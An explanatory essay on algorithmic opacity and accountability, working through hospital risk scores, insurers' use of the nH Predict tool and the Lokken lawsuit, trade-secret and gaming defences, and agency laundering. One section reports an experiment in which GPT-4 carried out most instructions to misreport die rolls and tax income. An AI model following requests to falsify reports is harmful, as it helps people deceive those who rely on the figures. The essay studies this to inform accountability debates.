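# Algorithmic Opacity and Accountability in AI-Assisted Decisions, with Clinical Judgment as the Test Case

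## What are algorithmic opacity and accountability?

Algorithmic opacity means that people who need to assess a system's output cannot find out how or why the system produced it. Accountability means that a decision-maker must explain and justify their conduct to a reviewer who can question it, judge it and impose consequences. The reviewer may be a regulator, a court, a shareholder, a board, a supervisor or a patient. Opacity threatens accountability wherever an organisation uses software to make or support decisions about people, including decisions about lending, sentencing and medical treatment. Medicine is a good test case because doctors already answer for their decisions to supervisors, professional bodies and courts.

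In an invented but ordinary case, a hospital doctor plans to send a patient with a chest infection home on antibiotic tablets. When she opens the patient's record, a panel shows a high risk score for deterioration within a day. She keeps the patient in, switches to an intravenous antibiotic, and signs a note that gives the temperature, the breathing rate, the X-ray findings and her plan, but does not mention the score.

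A supervisor who reads the note a week later can check whether the drug suited the infection, whether the dose was right, and whether the findings justify a night in hospital. But although nobody set out to hide anything, he cannot learn from the note that the doctor first meant to discharge the patient, that she changed her mind because of a score, or that the score tends to be too high for patients like this one. He could ask her, but only if he suspected something, and she may not know how much the score influenced her. The hospital's computers may not have logged what was on the screen.

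When doctors leave a model's influence out of their clinical notes, they can hide a shared source of error. The same model scores every patient in the hospital, so if it errs in one direction, dozens of doctors may err with it, and their notes will look like dozens of independent judgments. The omission looks harmless partly because clinical notes have never listed every influence on a decision, such as a remembered lecture or a colleague's remark.

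### The software involved

The panel in the example runs on a predictive model, a formula that uses facts about a new case to estimate something not yet known. Developers adjust the formula until its estimates closely match the outcomes in earlier patients' records. They then test it on records they held back, because a formula can fit old cases very well and fail on new ones. Some predictive models are short enough to work through on paper, while others combine thousands of inputs.

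In *Algorithmic Decision-Making Based on Machine Learning from Big Data*, De Laat (2017) explains why machine-learning models are harder to account for than a restaurant ranking. The ranking adds up diners' direct ratings of the food, whereas a loan model predicts repayment from indirect indicators such as a history of credit card use. Anyone who challenges the prediction therefore has to ask why the developer chose that indicator, which data the model learned from, and whether those data were already skewed against some group.

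A large language model also makes predictions, but it predicts text. Its developer trains it on a vast body of writing to continue a passage, then trains it further to follow instructions. The resulting system can summarise a patient's record or answer a clinical question in fluent prose. Either kind of model can serve as clinical decision support, which is software that gives a clinician patient-specific information, alerts or recommendations during care. The organisation that builds a system is its developer, and the organisation that uses it is its deployer (here, the hospital).

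Such software can influence its user through nudges and automation bias. A nudge presents choices in a way that makes one more likely to be picked without removing the others. For example, the box for the intravenous drug might be pre-ticked. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated suggestion even when other available information shows that it is wrong.

### Where opacity comes from

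Jenna Burrell, in *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016), distinguished three sources of opacity that people often confuse. The first is deliberate secrecy, as when a vendor refuses to disclose its formula to a hospital. The second is a lack of expertise, when the people affected by a system or in charge of it do not have the training to understand it, though specialists could explain it. The third is technical complexity, when a model's calculations are so hard for humans to understand that even its developers cannot say why a given patient scored high.

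In *Through a Glass, Darkly*, the legal scholar Simon Chesterman (2020) makes a closely parallel distinction between proprietary, complex and natural opacity, and considers how to address each. A court can order an owner to hand over proprietary information. Experts can explain a complex system, so Chesterman's "complex" matches the expertise gap, not technical complexity as defined above. Natural opacity, which comes with some deep learning methods, has no familiar remedy. Society may need new kinds of explanation, may have to accept that some machine-made decisions have no explanation, or may decide to keep machines out of certain decisions.

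*Deep opacity in AI* (Müller, 2025) treats opacity as a relation between a person and a system, so the same model can be opaque to a patient and clear to its programmer. In Müller's "shallow opacity", a bank tells a customer "the system has decided" when it could find out the reasons. In "standard opacity" the analysts do not know the reasons either, and in "deep opacity" they could not possibly know them. The distinction matters because an organisation can present a shallow case as a deep one. A claim that a system is a black box is incomplete until someone has established to whom it is opaque and whether anybody has tried to find out how it works. Müller also points out that a person who asks why a bank refused a loan wants a justification, which a list of causes may not supply.

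None of Burrell's three sources fits the hospital case well. Suppose the deterioration score is a simple sum of five vital signs, published in a journal, that any doctor could recompute by hand. The secrecy, the expertise gap and the technical complexity all disappear, but the supervisor still cannot tell that the score changed the treatment. He lacks a fact about the decision, which information about the model cannot supply. This is undisclosed influence, which occurs when software affects a human decision and the decision-maker, the reviewer or the person affected is not told.

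In *Accountable Artificial Intelligence*, a study of public administration, Busuioc (2020) explains that when an algorithm informs a human decision, a reviewer has to examine both how the system reached its output and what part that output played in the human's decision. Busuioc calls the second particularly critical to meaningful oversight.

The hospital supervisor could perhaps get the information he needs, but has no reason to ask for it. In a well-known American sentencing case, the defendant had the opposite problem: he knew what to ask for but could not get it. Police in Wisconsin arrested Eric Loomis in 2013 in connection with a drive-by shooting, and he pleaded guilty to lesser charges. Before sentencing, the court ordered an assessment with COMPAS, a commercial program that rates on a scale of one to ten how likely a defendant is to commit further crimes. As Chesterman recounts,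 the judge cited the assessment in justifying a six-year prison sentence, so everyone knew it had been used. But the company treated the algorithm as a trade secret, and neither Loomis nor his lawyer could see or question how it had produced the figures.

### What accountability requires

"Accountability" is a loose word. *Algorithmic Accountability in Context* observes that computer science never clearly defined it, and cites a finding that most attempts to implement it either give no definition or borrow one from a dictionary. The definition at the head of this section comes from Mark Bovens, a scholar of public administration who wanted a test for whether European Union bodies were accountable at all. Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), describes a relationship between an "actor" and a "forum", here the decision-maker and the reviewer. Account-giving then runs through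 four steps:

- **Information.** The decision-maker is under an obligation, formal or informal, to tell the reviewer what was done and to explain it.
- **Questioning.** The reviewer can challenge the adequacy of the information or the legitimacy of the conduct.
- **Judgment.** The reviewer approves or condemns.
- **Consequences.** The decision-maker may face a fine, discipline, a claim for compensation or a damaged reputation.

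Scholars have disputed whether consequences belong in the definition of accountability. Bovens includes them because the possibility of consequences distinguishes being held to account from giving out information voluntarily. No penalty has to follow, and if one does, someone other than the reviewer can impose it. For example, an ombudsman can expose a failure and leave parliament to act.

The kinds of opacity obstruct this process at different points. Under deliberate secrecy, the reviewer doesn't get the information. The reviewer can at least contest the refusal, and can sometimes test the system from outside by feeding it inputs and watching the outputs, though de Laat notes that this takes much labour and yields limited knowledge. When the obstacle is an expertise gap, the reviewer gets the information but doesn't understand it well enough to question it. A hospital board, for example,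 may receive two hundred pages of test statistics and be unable to tell which results are cause for concern.

Technical complexity also obstructs review, because no one can answer even a good question, such as why this patient scored high. The reviewer then has little basis for judging that output, but can still use the system's test results to judge the hospital's choice to use it. Developers often try to help by providing a post hoc explanation, an account of the output produced afterward by a separate method or by the model itself. Whether such explanations help a reviewer is an empirical question.

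Undisclosed influence is a stranger problem because the accountability process can still be completed. A supervisor can read the doctor's note, question her about the findings, judge her plan, and decide whether to reprimand her, all based on an account that omits the AI system's influence on the decision. The direct remedy would be an audit trail, a record made at the time of what the system showed, to whom, and what that person then did.

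Consequences can also fall on the wrong person because outsiders struggle to work out who contributed what to an organisation's conduct. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands. Helen Nissenbaum had already applied the idea to computers in 1996. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) restates her four barriers to accountability: many hands, the excuse that bugs are unavoidable, the habit of blaming the computer, and ownership of software without liability for it. De Laat adds opacity as a fifth.

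One response to the problem of many hands is to judge each individual on their own contribution, which Bovens considers morally far more adequate than blaming everyone or only the person at the top. Medical disciplinary tribunals do this when they try to establish how far an individual physician's performance met professional standards. But a tribunal can only do that if it can separate the physician's part from the rest, and a note with only her signature records the whole decision as hers.

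### Transparency, liability and accuracy

Transparency is the related concept most often mistaken for accountability. It supplies information, which helps with the first step of accountability, but Bovens argues that it is not accountability because it need not involve scrutiny by any particular reviewer. A hospital could publish its full risk model on its website and never hear from anyone with the duty, skill or power to review it.

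Calls for transparency also tend not to specify what an organisation should disclose or to whom. De Laat divides what could be disclosed into the data, the building of the model and its use in decisions, and divides the possible audience into oversight bodies, affected individuals and the general public. De Laat starts from the position that everything should be open to everyone, but ends by recommending full transparency only for oversight bodies, at least for now.

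Legal liability concerns who must compensate for a harm or bear some other legal penalty. *Establishing and evaluating trustworthy AI* treats liability as a part of accountability, while the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* warns that focusing only on who must pay overlooks other useful aspects of responsibility, such as answerability. In Bovens's scheme, liability is one possible consequence at the end of the process. It can also arise without the earlier steps, as when a developer settles a claim without explaining anything. Conversely, a doctor might have to explain herself to a tribunal even though no patient was harmed and nobody owes damages.

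Accuracy is the hardest of the three to separate from accountability, because there is a respectable argument that accuracy is what counts in medicine. Chesterman notes that regulators allow drugs and procedures onto the market when trials show a net benefit, even if nobody knows precisely how they work. By that argument, a risk score should not have to meet a higher standard.

The argument is a strong objection to requiring that every model be intelligible, but a much weaker one to requiring a record. A hospital records which drug it gave, so a reviewer can trace a patient's harm to the drug even if nobody understands how the drug works. In the opening case, the note did not record the score. An overall accuracy figure also hides a system's error profile, meaning how its mistakes are distributed across types of error and groups of people. A model that is right nine times in ten may make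 most of its mistakes on one group. Reviewers also have to establish a system's accuracy and keep checking it. Chesterman argues that oversight encourages good decisions as well as punishing bad ones, so a system that escapes review loses chances to improve.

### Accountability as a social practice

In *Algorithmic Accountability in the Making* (2022), Deborah Johnson, a scholar of technology and ethics, describes accountability as a social practice whose purpose is to constrain power. It consists of actors, forums, shared norms, public performances of calling to account, and sanctions. Johnson thinks much of the debate about AI rests on too narrow an idea of accountability, which treats opacity as the whole problem. Writers identified the opacity of algorithms as the obstacle, so transparency became the remedy. They then equated transparency with explainability, and engineers began working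 on algorithms that generate explanations. The people and organisations that design and use an algorithm can be held accountable, but the algorithm itself cannot, because it cannot hold obligations or face consequences.

Johnson compares accountability for algorithms with accountability for a bridge collapse. Investigators who find that a beam failed then ask whether the manufacturer made it properly, whether the engineers specified the right dimensions, whether the contractor installed it correctly, and whether whoever controlled the traffic let too much weight onto the bridge. Each question relies on a standard, which lets investigators say who fell short. In 2022, Johnson found few comparable norms for algorithms, either for design choices, such as when a model is accurate enough, or for whether an organisation should use one at all. Without such norms, a reviewer who could see exactly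 how a model worked might still be unable to say that anybody had done wrong.

Johnson also amends Bovens, whose account describes settled arrangements in which both sides accept that an explanation is due. A factory may refuse to tell local residents what it releases into the water because no law requires it to disclose this. Johnson thinks such a dispute may be a sign that accountability is forming, since repeated public demands can create the belief that an answer is owed. Johnson argues that even an evasive answer, such as a report on the company's charitable work, reinforces that belief. This seems optimistic, since an evasive report might equally satisfy the public and end the questions.

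The broader argument is persuasive for the hospital case, where the supervisor would learn nothing about what happened if the model were made transparent. But the argument has limits, because norms are hard to write for conduct that no one can observe, and Busuioc treats information and explanation as the foundation of any judgment. Johnson does not deny this, and grants that transparency can help hold people to account.

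Medicine is better placed than most fields to hold people accountable, because it already has tribunals, professional standards and sanctions. It is less settled whether those standards expect a doctor who relied on an algorithm's score to say so in the clinical note, and how much they expect her to answer for when the hospital chose the software and another company built it.

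## How does opacity protect a decision from review?

When one organisation builds the software, another chooses it and an employee signs the decision, each can refer anyone who challenges the decision to the next. Another invented case resembles the American dispute over a tool called nH Predict. A health insurer uses software to help decide how long it will pay for patients' rehabilitation. An 81-year-old woman is recovering from a broken hip, and her doctor asks for four weeks. The software predicts that she will be ready to go home after 16 days, a claims officer approves 16 days, and the woman's son asks why.

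The claims officer truthfully tells him that the software predicted 16 days. Her answer is understandable, since she did not build the software and may have forty other files to get through. But he still doesn't know whether she read the doctor's letter, whether she was free to approve more days, or whether she would have chosen 16 days without the prediction.

The insurer tells him that it bought the software from a specialist company, which is better placed to explain it. This is also partly right, because a deployer often cannot inspect a product it has licensed. However, the insurer decided to buy the product and set the rules for staff who disagree with a prediction, and it can explain those decisions without seeing inside the model. It could also have questioned the vendor before signing the contract. In *The Black Box is Usually a Choice*, the legal scholar Ignacio Cofone (2026) advises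 buyers to ask what a system optimises for, how its errors fall on different groups, and how the vendor tested it. He treats a vendor's lack of performance data as a warning sign.

The developer gives the son two reasons for not explaining the prediction: nobody can say exactly why the model produced 16 for this patient, and the model is a trade secret. Both may be true, but neither prevents the developer from saying what outcome it trained the model to predict, whose records it used, or how often the predictions turned out to be wrong. The developer adds that its product only makes predictions and that the insurer's staff make the decisions, which sends the son back to the claims officer.

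Everyone in this chain has told him the truth about one part of the process and left someone else to explain the reasons.

The developer also chose the kind of model it now calls too complex to explain. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, point out that switching to a more explainable model often reduces performance only slightly, though the loss varies. Even if the developer cannot explain a prediction, it can explain why it thought the extra accuracy justified using a less explainable model.

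### Decision-makers as agents of the public

A principal-agent problem arises when one party (the principal) relies on another (the agent) to act on its behalf, but the agent has different interests and knows more about what it is doing than the principal does. A homeowner who knows nothing about pipes and pays a plumber by the hour has this problem.

Cofone and Strandburg apply this idea to developers and deployers, with the public as the principal. It fits a government agency easily, because the agency exercises power delegated by the public. Applying it to a private company is more contestable. They argue that discrimination and consumer protection laws give private firms duties to the public when they make decisions about jobs, housing or credit, which makes the firms the public's agents for certain purposes. An insurer's directors might reply that they work for their shareholders. Cofone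 and Strandburg leave open how far the public duties should extend, so the argument is most secure where a statute already governs how a firm must treat people. But much of the argument holds even if one rejects the word "agent", because the insurer still knows more than its patients do and still avoids most of the consequences of its mistakes.

The interests of the public and the decision-maker can diverge when the developer designs the system. Nobody can directly measure how much rehabilitation a patient needs, so the developer uses a measurable proxy. It might train the model on how long earlier patients stayed, because those figures are already on file. But if earlier patients left when their insurance ran out, the model's predicted recovery times will reflect the old limits on payment. Patients bear most of the harm from a bad proxy, but the developer would have to pay for a better one.

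Decision-makers may also work hardest to avoid the errors that other people will notice. Cofone and Strandburg give the example of officials who worry more about releasing a defendant who reoffends than about detaining people unnecessarily. Automation doesn't remove this kind of bias, because somebody still chooses the data and the target. Amazon developed a program to screen CVs, apparently trained it on its own past hiring, and found that it disadvantaged women. A single choice by the program's designers affected every applicant, whereas managers had made biased choices one applicant at a time.

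The interests of the decision-maker and the public diverge again over disclosing how the system works. Disclosure exposes a company to lawsuits, bad publicity and competition, while most of the benefits go to other people. A company will therefore tend to resist disclosure more than the public would want, even if its staff are honest. No company will admit that it wants to hide a careless design, so a company that does will cite trade secrets and the risk of people gaming the system, just as one with legitimate concerns would. Cofone and Strandburg conclude that reviewers should not take either defence at face value.

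The theory predicts which way a company's claims will be biased, but it cannot show that any particular refusal is dishonest. Cofone and Strandburg support it with examples but do not count how often secrecy has concealed a bad design. A reviewer therefore needs a way to tell a suspicious refusal from a reasonable one. Cofone and Strandburg propose starting with the error profile.

### Who bears the mistakes

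Suppose the insurer receives 10,000 requests for care and can choose between two systems. It would decide 1,000 requests wrongly with either system, so both are 90% accurate.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful denials | 500 | 950 |
| Wrongful approvals | 500 | 50 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| **If 5,000 requests deserve approval** | | |
| Share of deserving requests denied | 10% | 19% |
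| Share of undeserving requests approved | 10% | 1% |
| **If 9,500 requests deserve approval** | | |
| Share of deserving requests denied | 5.3% | 10% |
| Share of undeserving requests approved | 100% | 10% |

Patients bear half of the errors with System A and 95% with System B, and the insurer bears the rest. The insurer also approves 900 fewer requests with System B, regardless of how many deserve approval. If an average approval costs $10,000, System B saves the insurer $9 million, half of it by denying care to 450 additional patients who should have received it. The insurer could truthfully advertise either system as 90% accurate without disclosing this difference.

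There may be a good reason for a system to make one kind of error more often than another. Criminal courts accept that some guilty people will go free because convicting an innocent person is worse. Cofone and Strandburg make a similar case for food stamps, where refusing a family in need probably does more harm than paying one that does not qualify. The same reasoning would favour wrongful approvals over wrongful denials in health care, so an insurer that chose System B would need to justify that choice.

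They also say that random errors should produce a symmetric profile, but this is true only of error rates, not of the number of errors. If 9,500 of the 10,000 requests deserve approval, System B wrongly decides one in ten of both the deserving and the undeserving requests, while System A approves every undeserving one. Even though patients bear 950 of System B's errors, a reviewer needs to know how many requests deserved approval before concluding that someone designed it to favour the insurer.

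To build an error profile, someone must also establish what the right decisions were. Cofone and Strandburg suggest examining a sample of cases more closely, following up past decisions, or using the developer's test data. For the insurer, independent doctors could reassess a few hundred requests without seeing the predictions. Successful appeals would be a poor substitute because many patients never appeal. If a company has no error profile for a system that makes important decisions, Cofone and Strandburg count that against the company and suggest that policymakers might ban the system's continued use.

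Errors can also fall unevenly on different groups of patients. In one example, a system with a 10% error rate overall is right 97% of the time for one group and 65% of the time for another, which is possible if the second group makes up about 22% of the people. Even equal error rates can hide differences in the type of error. COMPAS, the sentencing program in the Loomis case, had similar overall error rates for Black and white defendants, but it more often wrongly predicted that Black defendants would reoffend and that white defendants would not.

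Cofone and Strandburg go too far in saying that identical error profiles make it reasonable to conclude that a system is unbiased, because the records used to measure the errors may be skewed. They themselves note that COMPAS's developers used rearrest as a sign of reoffending, and that racial bias affects who gets arrested. Under their more modest main proposal, a strong disparity between groups or an unexplained tilt would create a presumption in favour of disclosure, and the decision-maker would have to justify the pattern or reveal more.

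### When trade secrecy is a sound defence

Cofone and Strandburg present the argument for trade secrecy, which is that companies will not pay to develop a system if competitors can copy it cheaply. This is a sound reason for withholding a model's inner workings when the developer sells the product in a competitive market, rivals could use the disclosed information to copy it, and the developer has no other way to recover its investment. Patents, copyright or a head start may be enough to recover the investment without secrecy.

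The defence is weak when a public agency builds its own system, because taxpayers have already paid for the work. It is also weak when an agency commissions a system, since the developer can include its research costs in the price. A developer that sells the same product to many customers has a stronger defence.

Even a good claim to secrecy should not last indefinitely. Competitors can usually defeat a trade secret by taking the product apart or inventing the same thing independently. Harder inventions take longer to copy, which gives their owners more time to profit. Cofone and Strandburg argue that this balance fails for decision-making systems. A rival never obtains the insurer's software, sees only scattered decisions about individual patients, and lacks the claims data that the insurer collected in the course of its business. The secret can therefore last longer than the developer needs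 to recover its investment.

Secrecy can also weaken the incentive to innovate, because markets reward good products only if buyers can tell which ones are good. The woman with the broken hip and the insurer may never find out whether 16 days was the right number. If the developer also withholds its test results, it can profit from a poor system as easily as from a good one.

Trade secrecy is thus a reasonable ground for withholding source code but a poor one for withholding error rates. Cofone and Strandburg say that publishing an error profile poses no legitimate threat to trade secrets. A rival might learn from the profile which patients a product serves badly and build a better one for them, but it would be competing on quality rather than copying. Under their argument, secrecy is easiest to justify for a very accurate system and almost impossible to justify for a bad one, so a developer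 has to disclose how well its system performs before it can make a convincing case for hiding the rest.

### When people could game the system

The other common defence is that people who know how a system works will manipulate it to get decisions they do not deserve. Cofone and Strandburg argue that a disclosure creates a serious risk of this only if four conditions hold:

- The proxy is loose enough that a person can satisfy it without deserving the result.
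- The disclosure concerns something that people can change.
- Changing it costs them less than they gain.
- The change does not make them any more deserving.

Suppose the insurer's software allows extra days for patients who report that they live alone. Living alone is only loosely related to medical need, and a patient could easily tick the box falsely without needing any more care. All four conditions hold, so the insurer has a good reason not to publish the rule, although it could still show it to a regulator. The insurer would have no good reason to hide that the software uses age and type of fracture, because patients cannot change them.

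Improving a proxy can also make it harder to game. Cofone and Strandburg imagine a charity that wants to hire people who are committed to community service. If it looks for ten hours of volunteering in total, applicants can easily fake their commitment, but few uncommitted people would volunteer for ten hours a week over five years. Accurate proxies are usually hard to game for this reason, but not always. If police identify gang members by watching a hideout that only the gang uses, the method may be very accurate until the gang finds out and moves.

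Some of what a company calls gaming may be patients correcting its errors. If the software refuses a patient because her form omitted the stairs at her home, telling her which facts matter would let her add the missing one. The mix of errors a system makes gives some indication of whether correction or gaming is more likely. A system with many wrongful denials and few wrongful approvals, like System B, leaves many mistakes for patients to correct, although that mix also suggests that the insurer does worry about undeserved approvals. An insurer that already tolerates many wrongful approvals is less convincing when it objects to disclosure because of gaming.

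Cofone and Strandburg accept that secrecy is sometimes the best available option, because a proxy that is both fair and hard to game may be too expensive to build. They would still require the company to explain why this is true of its system.

### Blaming the machine or the nearest human

A company can avoid questions about its own choices by presenting the software as the thing that needs explaining, without refusing to disclose anything. *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies* (Rubel, Castro and Pham, 2019) calls this "agency laundering", by analogy with money laundering, in which illegal cash is mixed with the income of a legitimate business.

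In their opening example, which involves no computers, the head of a university department wants to abolish a subject. She has the authority to do so but does not want a fight with the people who teach it, so she gives the decision to a committee whose members she knows will vote for abolition. When the teachers complain, she says that the committee decided.

On their definition, a person launders agency when she meets five conditions. She is morally responsible for some area of activity, and she arranges for another person or process to help cause what happens there. She presents that person or process as having qualities such as neutrality or reliability, which obscures her own part in causing the result. She therefore fails to give an adequate account of it. Preventing her colleagues from asking for her real reasons was wrong even if abolishing the subject was the right decision.

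Ordinary delegation can look almost identical to laundering. If the department head had set up the committee because she believed in democratic government, she would owe her colleagues an explanation only for setting it up, even if she could predict the vote. Similarly, an insurer is not laundering if it bought software in good faith and explains why. It would meet the definition if it chose the software because it would cut approvals, and then told patients that an objective assessment had determined their needs. A reviewer cannot tell these cases apart without knowing why the insurer chose the software, and the son in the example has no way to find that out.

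Rubel and colleagues also apply the term to companies that may only have been negligent. In 2017, journalists found that Facebook's automated system let advertisers target users in an antisemitic category, and the company said it had never intended or anticipated such use. Rubel and colleagues regard this as laundering because attention shifted to the algorithm and away from Facebook's decision to run it with little supervision. The case fits their definition, which does not require intent, but it stretches the metaphor, since people do not launder money by accident.

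Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, described blame moving in the opposite direction. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In what Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", a human operator who had little control over an automated system absorbs the blame when it fails, which protects the system and the organisations behind it. The claims officer is in this position if her manager expects her to follow the predictions and later disciplines her for approving too few days. A doctor who signs a note shaped by a risk score may be in the same position, and may also be legally liable.

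Agency laundering shifts blame from an organisation to its machine, whereas a moral crumple zone shifts it from the machine and its owners to the nearest human. Laundering is something a person or organisation does, while an employee can end up in a moral crumple zone without anyone planning it. The insurer could benefit from both in a single dispute. It could tell the patient that the software assessed her needs and tell a regulator that a trained member of staff made the final decision, and neither would then ask who chose System B.

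### Do people cheat more when they delegate to AI?

These accounts assume that people find it easier to get a dishonest result through a machine than to produce one themselves. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested this in 13 experiments. The experiments had more than 8,000 participants in total, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's press release of the same title.

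In the basic task, participants watched ten die rolls on a screen and reported each number, earning one cent per point reported. Everyone saw the same rolls, which totaled 35, so an honest person earned 35 cents and a person who always reported a six earned 60.

The researchers randomly assigned 597 people either to report the rolls themselves or to instruct a machine to report them in one of three ways. Of those who reported the rolls themselves, 95% were honest. That fell to about 75% among people who wrote a rule for what the machine should report for each number, and to about 50% among people who picked one of three sets of example reports to train it. Among people who set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit", about 15% were honest. In a second study of 801 people, those in the machine conditions could choose whether to delegate. About half did, and their honesty rates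 were nearly the same as in the first study.

Köbis and colleagues think the dial makes cheating easier because a person can turn it towards profit and leave the method to the machine. She never has to write "if the die shows one, report six", which would make it clear to her that she was asking for a lie. The 15% figure depends on a strict definition of honesty, since the researchers counted anyone who set the dial even one notch away from full accuracy as at least a partial cheat. But their main findings held when they compared the numbers reported instead, and when they changed the labels on the dial.

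The results were different when people wrote instructions in ordinary language. In the die-roll version, 390 participants wrote instructions for both a human agent and an AI agent. They described about a quarter of their instructions as asking for some cheating, and the researchers found no evidence that they asked machines to cheat more. In a similar experiment about declaring income for tax, participants asked machines to cheat slightly more than human agents. On average, they intended machines to declare 82.9% of income and human agents to declare 85.0%.

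Human and machine agents differed more in whether they obeyed. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development reports that human agents carried out 42% of requests for full cheating in the die-roll task, although they could earn a bonus for following instructions, while GPT-4 carried out 93%. In the tax task, the figures were 26% and 61%. The most effective safeguard was an explicit ban on misreporting, added to the end of each user's instructions. Developers have since superseded GPT-4 and the three other models tested, so these results are a poor guide to how current systems would respond. This limitation does not apply to the finding about the dial, because those experiments used a simple algorithm.

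The experiments are only indirect evidence about organisations. The participants were Americans recruited online who acted alone, could earn at most 60 cents, and had no manager or career to consider. A company has much more money at stake and can divide a dishonest task among many people, but it may also have lawyers, auditors and colleagues who object. Köbis and colleagues did not test secrecy either, since nobody would hold the participants to account. The experiments are good evidence for a narrower claim, that people request more dishonesty when they can state a goal and leave out the method. By that reasoning, a manager who would never write a rule refusing care to patients who need it might still tell a developer to minimise spending.

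In a supplementary study that more closely resembles how an organisation buys software, participants chose an agent after seeing its past die-roll reports. They preferred dishonest agents, whether human or machine, and were more likely to choose a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest human. An insurer that picks a product because other insurers cut their costs with it makes a similar choice, though it may not know whether the savings came from wrongful denials.

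People were using agents in this way before AI. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* describes an earlier experiment in which people choosing someone to share out money for them tended to pick whoever would give the least away. The paper itself found that people cooperated more in a game about a shared risk when they delegated to artificial agents. Delegating to a machine therefore does not always make people behave worse, and the effect may depend on what the task rewards and how people give their instructions.

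Köbis and colleagues also mention that delegating to a machine may leave more evidence than delegating to a person. A manager can hint to an employee that she should approve fewer requests, and nobody will have a record of it. If he sets a spending target in the software, the setting may still be on file when someone challenges a decision.

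## What can people harmed by an opaque system make its owner disclose?

A spending target on file helps an outsider only if she has a legal right to see it. In the United States, she usually has to sue first and then request documents in discovery, the pretrial stage when each side must hand over material relevant to the claims. Families in the nH Predict dispute have been doing this since November 2023, when they filed *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group* in a federal court in Minnesota.

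### The dispute over nH Predict

Gene Lokken was 91 when he fractured his leg and ankle in 2022. He had a Medicare Advantage plan, in which a private insurer provides the benefits of Medicare, the American public insurance programme mainly for older people. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, an article critical of the company in the newsletter HEALTH CARE un-covered. His family paid for nearly a year of further care until he died.

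nH Predict compares a patient with about six million earlier patients and estimates how long she will need to stay in a skilled nursing facility, which provides short-term nursing and therapy after a hospital stay. It also estimates how much function she will regain, how much help she will need at home, and how likely she is to return to hospital. The company behind it, naviHealth, began reviewing claims for UnitedHealth in July 2019 and became part of UnitedHealth in May 2020.

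The *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) alleges that UnitedHealth used the tool in place of medical professionals, overrode patients' own doctors, and knew that the tool had a 90% error rate. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*, the plaintiffs also allege that the company disciplined and dismissed employees who departed from the tool's predictions. No court has yet decided whether these allegations are true.

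Citing internal naviHealth documents, HEALTH CARE un-covered reports that the company set a 2023 target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the days the algorithm projected. For a single 20-day stay, 1% is less than five hours, so the target makes sense only as an average over many patients. A staff member could then let one patient stay longer but would have to make up the extra days by shortening other patients' stays. If the report is right, the company used an estimate of how long patients usually stay as a limit on how long they could stay.

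In *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), UnitedHealth Group denies that the nH Predict tool makes coverage determinations. It says that about 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, can approve coverage but cannot deny it. Coordinators who cannot establish that a stay is medically necessary refer the case to one of about 122 medical directors. These physicians, the company says, apply Medicare's criteria to each patient without relying on nH Predict.

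The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. UnitedHealth also says that coordinators use nH Predict to help schedule reviews of whether a stay is still necessary, and that their clinical judgment ultimately determines the schedule. If the tool predicts 16 days for a patient whose doctor wants four weeks, a coordinator might schedule a review for day 15 instead of day 22. A physician could then end coverage based solely on his own judgment, but he would be deciding a week earlier because of the software. A rule that only physicians can deny care does not prevent this influence.

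A Senate investigation, cited in Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins's *Order* (2026) for the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, also supports the plaintiffs. Investigators found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-acute care (care after a hospital stay) more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. This is good evidence that something changed, but weaker evidence that the tool was responsible, because UnitedHealth adopted the software at the same time as it handed the reviews to naviHealth's staff, who had their own training and procedures.

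In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the original claims, holding that the federal Medicare Act overrides state-law claims that would require a court to decide whether patients deserved more benefits. He let two claims proceed, for breach of contract and breach of the implied duty of good faith. UnitedHealth had promised in its plan documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make claim decisions. To decide whether the company kept that promise, a court must determine who or what made the decisions, but not whether any denial was medically wrong.

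### What the court ordered UnitedHealth to hand over

The plaintiffs asked for seven categories of information, and Elkins ruled on them on 9 March 2026.

| Category | What the court ordered | What it refused |
|---|---|---|
| Policies and training | Policies and training for skilled nursing facility claims since 2017, and documents discussing or analysing nH Predict | Documents on compliance with accepted medical standards, and anything on two other kinds of facility |
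| Development of nH Predict | How it works, its goals and expected benefits, whether its designers meant it to supplant physicians' decisions, and who they were | Its data, rules, source code and medical guidelines |
| Business and finance | Documents on buying naviHealth to handle post-acute claims, and on projected savings | General figures for value, revenue and profit |
| Investigations | Documents on government investigations of nH Predict or other AI in post-acute claims | Internal investigations of other algorithms |
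| Staff incentives | Evaluations, pay and discipline of care coordinators and medical directors since November 2017 | The same records for all other naviHealth employees |
| Oversight | The internal AI Review Board's documents on nH Predict, and its members' names | Nothing |
| People involved | Contact details of the clinicians who helped decide to end coverage for 300 patients, and the names of everyone who trained such staff to use nH Predict | Details of the clinicians for every patient in the proposed class |

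Elkins refused to order disclosure of the source code because she was not persuaded that it was relevant to the contract claims. She did not rely on the trade-secret defence. The plaintiffs could work out from the code how the program turns a patient's age and diagnosis into a prediction of 16 days, but not whether a medical director read the patient's file or whether a coordinator's pay depended on matching the predictions. Training materials, pay records and the clinicians' testimony are much better evidence of those two things.

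A reviewer does sometimes need a system's data or rules. A patient who claimed that the tool consistently underestimated the needs of people living alone would need the data, and perhaps the rules. The *Lokken* plaintiffs don't need them because their surviving claims do not depend on whether the predictions were any good. What a reviewer needs to see depends on the questions she is trying to judge, and in this case the Medicare Act had already limited those questions.

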